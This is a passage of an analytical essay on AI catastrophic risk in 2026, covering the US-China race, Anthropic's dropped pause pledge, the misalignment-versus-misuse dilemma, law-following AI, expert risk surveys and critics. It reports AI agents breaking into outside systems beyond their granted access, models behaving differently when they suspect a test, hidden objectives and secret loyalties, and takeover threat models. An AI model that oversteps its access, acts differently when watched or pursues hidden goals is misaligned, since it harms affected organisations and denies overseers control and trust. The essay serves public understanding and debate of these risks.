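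Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. But they warn that American talk of a race could start one. RAND, the American research organisation, has compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may press on because it fears slowing down would give the other a decisive lead.

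### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Competition has already changed one company's safety rules. Anthropic used to promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing the risks of its own models, to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

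That may well be true, but every developer can use the same argument. If they all do, nobody will pause unless they are comfortably ahead or everyone stops together. The temptation to cut corners is also strongest in a close race. Competition doesn't remove all caution, though. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had strong competitors. And since many of those competitors are American, a deal with China wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

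### What came of the attempts to slow down

In July 2026 a letter called for "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to bringing in outside evaluators and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace is harder. Mark Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need to slow down, and Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

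The government's position had not softened much by late November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said it needed watching. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, by contrast, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Outside evaluators might reveal that a company was taking dangerous risks, but they wouldn't make its competitors slow down.

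Diplomacy went further than might have been expected. When Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could help if, for example, one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

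Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions". The first limit could cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to something like an invasion. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

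VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. Even a clear rule could be hard to apply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. A person would still be involved, but might do little more than approve its recommendation.

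Such an agreement could reduce the risk that machines start a war by mistake. It would do little to ease the fear of falling behind, because it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that competition would continue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

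## Does making AI obedient replace one danger with the other?

Keeping people in charge of AI, as Trump and Xi agreed to do for military decisions, protects everyone else only if the people in charge don't abuse their position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) present this as a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where an "aligned" AI is one that tries to do what its designers or users want, whether that is good or bad. If developers fail to align a superintelligence, it may take over. If they succeed, it will do what the people who control it want, and they may want to rule everyone else.

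A would-be dictator couldn't rely on a misaligned system for a plot that took months of coordinated work, because it might drop his plan halfway or pursue one of its own. Alignment removes that obstacle. A superintelligence capable of overpowering humanity for its own ends could presumably also do so on a dictator's behalf.

### Which kinds of alignment help a dictator

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma can be escaped, depending on whose goals the AI serves. An AI aligned with everybody would take into account the people whom an AI aligned with one general would ignore. In practice, though, anyone able to retrain the system could use the same methods that instilled those goals to replace them with his own.

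The danger also depends on whether the AI's goals change when people's goals do. Suppose an army aligns its drones with its present commanders, who want to defend the constitution. Under static alignment, the drones keep that goal even if plotters replace the commanders, whereas under dynamic alignment they adopt the plotters' goals. Static alignment is therefore safer against a coup, but more dangerous if the army set the goal badly or later has good reason to change it.

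The table gives their view of some current approaches, in simplified form.

| Approach | Effect on takeover risk | Effect on misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on people's ratings of its answers | Brings its behaviour closer to what people want | Makes it more useful to bad users too, though training it to refuse some requests offsets part of this |
| Editing a model's internal representations | Can make it more honest or less inclined to seek power | Lets developers push it the other way |
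| Making AI easy to correct | Lets people replace bad goals | Lets people replace good ones |
| Making behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs | Preserves good goals, but also bad ones | Makes it harder to trick a model into helping |
| Slowing races and requiring outside risk assessments | Allows more time to find faults | Allows institutions more time to prepare |

They conclude that some influential techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter speculative and examine only a few techniques. Their case is weaker for misuse by ordinary users than for misuse by developers. They argue that a model with no training in helpfulness would be less dangerous, even if it never refused anything. That may be true, but hardly anyone would buy such a model, so the realistic alternative to a helpful model that refuses dangerous requests is one that complies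 with them. However, a developer, or a government that controls the developer, can train the refusals away and keep the helpfulness.

Even alignment that increased misuse could be worth having, as they accept. Let *m* be the chance that AI obeys its holders, *T* the chance of a catastrophic takeover if it doesn't, and *U* the chance of catastrophic misuse if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is

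(1 − *m*)*T* + *mU*.

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, more alignment helps whenever *T* is greater than *U*, as long as *U* stays the same. These figures are invented.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 50%, *T* = 50%, *U* = 10% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| *m* rises to 90% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| *m* rises to 90% and *U* to 30% | 5% | 27% | 32% |

In this example, better alignment nearly doubles the risk of misuse but halves the total risk. It would increase the total only if it also made an obedient AI much more dangerous, perhaps by leading people to build one before governments are ready.

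### Power, whoever directs it

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks alignment work speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. He argues that the root danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines directed it. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to end humanity. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen doesn't accept that great destruction must be expensive. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause billions of dollars of damage, even though the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection in 2014.

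Nielsen's main example of alignment work speeding up AI development is training on human ratings. Paul Christiano developed the method as safety research, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success helped start the current AI race. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would rather people worked on governance, on defences outside the AI companies, or on slowing development.

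An obvious reply is that a misaligned AI with the same power would be worse. A government in control of its AI systems could use them to detect dangerous weapons, and could sign a treaty and keep it. If nobody controlled the systems, better governance would come too late. Nielsen agrees that safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. Swimmers need strong arms, but a swimmer who only lifted weights would get worse at swimming. His colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if one superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen answered that companies will supply plenty of alignment anyway, because customers want it.

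That answer is hard to reconcile with the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on outside organisations, which suggest that companies haven't supplied enough. It also weakens his accusation, because if companies would do the work anyway, a researcher who quits hardly slows them down.

### Small groups

Nielsen also worries about people who have no hope of ruling. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than it intended. Nielsen fears that AI could give such groups the competence they have lacked.

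There is little evidence that AI has done this for beginners. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). With so few people finishing, the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. It also provides little evidence about experienced scientists or models released since.

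Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more worrying. The company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model may help people who already have skill and money long before it can make up for a lack of both.

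Protection against small groups therefore relies partly on models that disobey their users. It also relies on keeping secret the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone with the weights can reverse a model's safety training. But secrecy leaves the most powerful systems with a few companies and governments, which makes an AI-enabled coup easier.

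### Would a human dictator be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or a small group. He argues that today's models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people because developers reward them for these traits, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty.

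But comparing the average model with the average person is a mistake, as Davidson recognises, because most people would never seize the world. Suppose we score values so that people average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that AI systems average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about them, and that any person or AI scoring below −2 seizes power if it can.

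| | Average score | Share that would seize power | Average score of those that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 16% | −3.6 |

Davidson thinks it is misleading to picture AI as better on average but the AI that takes over as worse than the person who does. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for the law and other people's rights than on how good its long-term goals are. Training might instil decent goals but not that respect. If respect and goals were unrelated, the AI systems that took over would still average 1. Human dictators tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and they are more likely than AI to hurt people out of revenge or sadism. He adds that a person might make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, unless the person took an AI's advice.

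Davidson also gives a reason to doubt his conclusion. Developers increasingly train agents on automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than being kind. A system with drives shaped by such training might fill the future with activity worthless to people. In the comments on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought his view held only if alignment was easy. Another argued that AI was much more likely than people to cause extinction, since hardly any competent person wants everyone dead and most human desires involve other people. A third replied that a dictator might kill nearly everyone if he could replace them with machines he preferred.

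An AI takeover seems more likely than a human one to end in extinction. Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 per cent, and it is hard to see why a human takeover would carry a similar risk. People living under a tyrant might also regain their freedom, though a workforce of perfectly loyal AI would make that much harder. Davidson may well be right that some human regimes would be worse than some AI ones, but his overall view depends on an AI having broadly good goals even when its training has failed to stop it from taking over the world.

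### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI that obeyed people only within limits might reduce both dangers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require these limits in high-stakes settings such as government. Agents would serve the people they worked for but refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

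Human agents already have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Penalties after the event give weak protection against a government, because immunity often shields officials and the state. Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each rule into code, but today's models can read statutes and cases directly. Many crimes require a guilty mind, which an AI may not have. As one solution, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether the AI did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

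Under this proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but not the full rights of legal persons, so it doesn't require the property rights that Salib and Goldstein favour. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this combination of duties and limited rights. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them state power. This would be difficult because models sometimes behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

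A limit of this kind also makes AI less useful to honest users, because the AI will sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake. The limit offers little protection against bad laws, either. In March 1933, Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI civil service that strictly followed the law might have carried out the cabinet's decrees, including some that a decent official would have resisted. A misaligned AI could also lobby to change any law that got in its way.

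Someone must also decide what is lawful. If the AI defers to the government's lawyers, a president can appoint lawyers who will approve his orders. If it relies on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it gains influence over how the state applies the law. Courts are the natural authority, but two of them disagreed for months about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the AI may have to act in seconds. It could carry out routine orders and wait for a judge before doing anything drastic and irreversible, such as dissolving a parliament, though waiting would delay its response in a real emergency.

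### Anthropic's rules on power

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies less on law and more on judgement. Anthropic uses the document in training to shape Claude's values, and wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The tests of legitimacy include whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts and elections can check that power, and whether they are acting openly.

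Anthropic also wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views for now, in case training has given it bad values. Anthropic says this doesn't mean "blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". Claude may decline to take part in something, but it shouldn't undermine properly authorised people who tell it to stop. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* compares this role to a conscientious objector's.

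This is a sensible way to limit both dangers, since an AI can refuse to join a coup without fighting its developers. But an executive who planned to seize power could retrain the model until it no longer refused, and a model that resisted retraining would be harder to correct if its values were bad. Anthropic can also amend the document. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make amendment difficult, because the document is still at best a second draft. *Project Almira* raises the opposite worry, that a new chief executive or a hostile buyer might not share Anthropic's values. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

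### Auditing for secret loyalties

Outside auditors could check whether a developer had retrained a model to secretly serve someone. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective suggested that they would need access to the model's internals and training data. They would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had examined, and repeat the work after each major update. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and model thieves as well as by users. Audits could make theft more likely, though, because each auditor with access to the weights might leak them.

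The auditors must be independent of whoever might be plotting. A company shouldn't choose the people who check its AI for hidden instructions from its chief executive, and a president shouldn't choose those who inspect the army's AI. Parliaments or courts could appoint the auditors, but the auditors would need clearance to see military secrets, and the executive branch usually controls that clearance.

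## How likely do informed people think each danger is, and why do they differ?

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. In autumn 2023 it asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

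AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and kept 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

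Only about one in ten of those invited replied. If the rest had answered 5 per cent on average, the overall mean would have been about 6 per cent instead of 18. Nobody knows what they would have answered, and the mean could also have been higher than 18. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts itself thinks that staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

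People who work on catastrophic risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Few people who think the risk is negligible would work on it or attend such a meeting.

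| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The Harvard audience chose from ranges instead of giving exact figures, and answered a slightly different question. But much of the gap between the rows is probably due to differences between the people who answered.

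### How wording changes the answer

All these questions combine extinction with disempowerment. Suppose someone sees a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover and accepts Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. They should answer 5 per cent if asked about extinction alone and 20 per cent if asked about extinction or disempowerment. If they also see a separate 10 per cent chance of a permanent human dictatorship, and count that as disempowerment, their answer to the combined question should be 30 per cent. One summit attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad.

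In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction given as the example. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported that the share was 41 to 51 per cent when the question named extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the version.

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The gap makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. This inconsistency is a reason not to read much into the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

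A survey figure can be mistaken for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23 per cent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected.

### Misuse or misalignment?

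Researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Between 69 and 72 per cent said the same about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations, and growing inequality. Only 46 per cent said it about powerful AI with badly set goals.

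A poll by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, asked 103 researchers in early October 2026 to name the biggest AI risk of the next ten years. The sample is small, but this is the only poll here taken after the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings. Misuse still came first, chosen by 39 people (37.9 per cent). Another 29 (28.2 per cent) chose structural effects, which included concentrated power as well as economic disruption, and 21 (20.4 per cent) chose misalignment.

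National security specialists in the United States have similar priorities. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72 per cent placed misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. The survey closed on 15 July, and its lead author said in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the loss-of-control incidents disclosed afterwards would surely have influenced the answers. AI company leaders also tend to name misuse in private, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all of them are most afraid of a pathogen that someone makes with AI's help.

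None of this shows that misuse is more likely to end in permanent catastrophe, since someone may reasonably worry more about fraud that is certain to happen than about an unlikely extinction. Researchers' answers also depend on whether the survey mentions the danger. When a team including Ananya Karanam of University College London let thousands of AI researchers describe their main worry in their own words, only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 10 per cent named misuse. No survey cited here asked respondents to compare the chance of an AI takeover with the chance of a permanent human dictatorship.

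The summit survey came closest, but it asked where resources should go. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people. Respondents leaned very slightly towards less work on misaligned AI. The organisers also reported wide agreement that risks from aligned AI, such as irreversible authoritarian rule, deserve much more attention than they get. Someone could agree that these risks are neglected and still think misaligned AI the likelier disaster. One critic objected that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for this priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views before reading the memos.

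Bengio similarly complains in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that public debate pays too little attention to the use of AI to preserve monopolies or help politicians keep power. Stuart Russell regards misuse as the larger risk over the next year or two, although most of his work concerns machines that escape human control.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* also quotes his caveat that "the risk from present models is low".

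Alex Turner, who co-authored the power-seeking theorem and had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", according to Semafor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance of extinction within three decades was 10 to 20 per cent.

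These are personal judgements, and they cover very different periods. The last column spreads each risk evenly over its period.

| Person | Estimate of human extinction | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% in 30 years | 0.4–0.7% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% in 10 years | More than 1% |
| Williams, September 2026 | 70% in 3 years, with no regulation or slowdown | 33% |
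| Irving, 2026 | About 50%, no period given | Unknown |
| Nanda, 2026 | At least 10%, no period given | Unknown |

Hubinger's figure sounds like Hinton's but implies a higher risk each year. Spreading that risk evenly across the years is also unrealistic, since Hubinger expects the danger to come from future models. Newspapers can easily misreport the time frame. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which would shorten the period from ten years to about four.

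The people who speak out are not typical of their companies either. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative.

"Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a much lower estimate. He puts the chance that people build superintelligent agents at 90 per cent, the chance that ordinary training fails to align them at 30 per cent, and the chance that better methods then fail too at 30 per cent. He adds a 40 per cent chance that near misses don't make people shut the systems down, and an 80 per cent chance that the systems could then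 kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6 per cent. He thinks catastrophic misuse is more likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after the near misses of 2026 and later resumed much of it. If this raised the chance of people carrying on despite near misses from 40 to 80 per cent, the total would double to 5.2 per cent. That would still be far below Irving's figure, mainly because the reviewer expects alignment to succeed.

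### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think superintelligence is the wrong thing to prepare for. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from people changing how they work. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals used a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. Even everyday use was limited in a survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite, which found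 that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. In their view, people became powerful by building tools and institutions, not through improvements in their brains, and they can use AI as another tool. A highly capable system has little power if it can't move money or run machinery without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore limit what systems may do, with audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs, and they expect such supervision to become a large part of human work. They doubt that AI will greatly outdo trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do.

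They respond to the paperclip story by arguing that nobody would give vast power to a system that hadn't proved reliable in smaller jobs, and that a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail those first. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, so they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies and prefer to make society better able to withstand misuse.

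Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute this view, because a proof shows that a system is capable but doesn't give it control over anything. Adoption across the economy may also stay gradual. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio. That would be a big increase on 2024 but far from replacing all human workers.

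Other events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI's agents had little power when their test began, and they gained more by breaking into systems they had not been given access to. Capability can therefore turn into power without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the companies had made ordinary security mistakes and could correct them. But their argument also depends on institutions being cautious, and the American military was using Claude in a war while still arguing with Anthropic about Claude's limits. AI companies are adopting AI even faster, and an intelligence explosion would begin inside them, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

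### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said they lacked lasting memory and an understanding of the physical world, and could reason and plan only in primitive ways. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, which he considers a trait of social species, and said that orangutans are clever but don't have it.

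According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), his case that catastrophe is avoidable depends on gradual progress and good defences. He expects superintelligence to emerge slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. He thinks an AI that tried to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

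LeCun's point about domination doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom, whose arguments apply to any AI with a goal that power would help it achieve. His description of language models now looks wrong for mathematics, where Claude has carried out long chains of original reasoning, though it may still hold for physical work. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to selected partners also counts against his expectation that breakthroughs will spread quickly, although competitors have usually caught up within months. The incidents so far have been recoverable, as he predicted, but all of them involved systems far short of superintelligence.

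### Is it hype?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and said they help the leading companies recruit. Saying that a product might end the world can also make it more appealing to investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

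Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. He added that many executives soften their language in public to sound sensible. The warnings have also brought the companies political trouble. A day after his resignation, the polling firm Data for Progress reported that 68 per cent of likely American voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Financial interest is a good reason to discount what employees say, but it doesn't explain why academics without a stake in the companies share the fear. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Svenska Dagbladet poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to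 80 per cent. Others called the evidence very weak, and some said too little was known to give a figure.

Critics of the 2023 survey also complained, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and poor working conditions. This could well happen, because politicians have limited time. But researchers seem able to worry about both. In the 2024 survey, their median estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes was 10 per cent, yet they were more concerned about false information.

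### Where the arguments part

Koçak and her co-authors tried to find out what the two sides disagree about. They took 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and had language models break each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. DeepSeek and Claude models did this separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their results. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The models also added premises that a speaker left unstated.

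This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one by a different speaker. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory and searched for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
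|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides disagree about what AI will become and how it will behave, though they mostly accept the same facts and both want humanity to survive. Pessimists tend to describe AI as something that emerges from training with goals its makers didn't choose. Optimists describe it as a designed product without the drives that evolution gave animals, or see no credible path to superintelligence soon. In the comparison between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the root disagreements were whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one, and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

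The method is limited because Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover the later judgements about who disagrees with whom. The existential risk category also mixes rogue AI with misuse, since LeCun's conclusion covers bioweapons as well as superintelligence. Values may matter more in a dispute about misuse alone, because people disagree about how much surveillance or concentrated power to accept in exchange for safety.

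Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which opposing experts held months of structured discussion, yet their views hardly converged. That project also traced the experts' dispute to forecasts and causal models, and new evidence ought to narrow disagreements of that kind.
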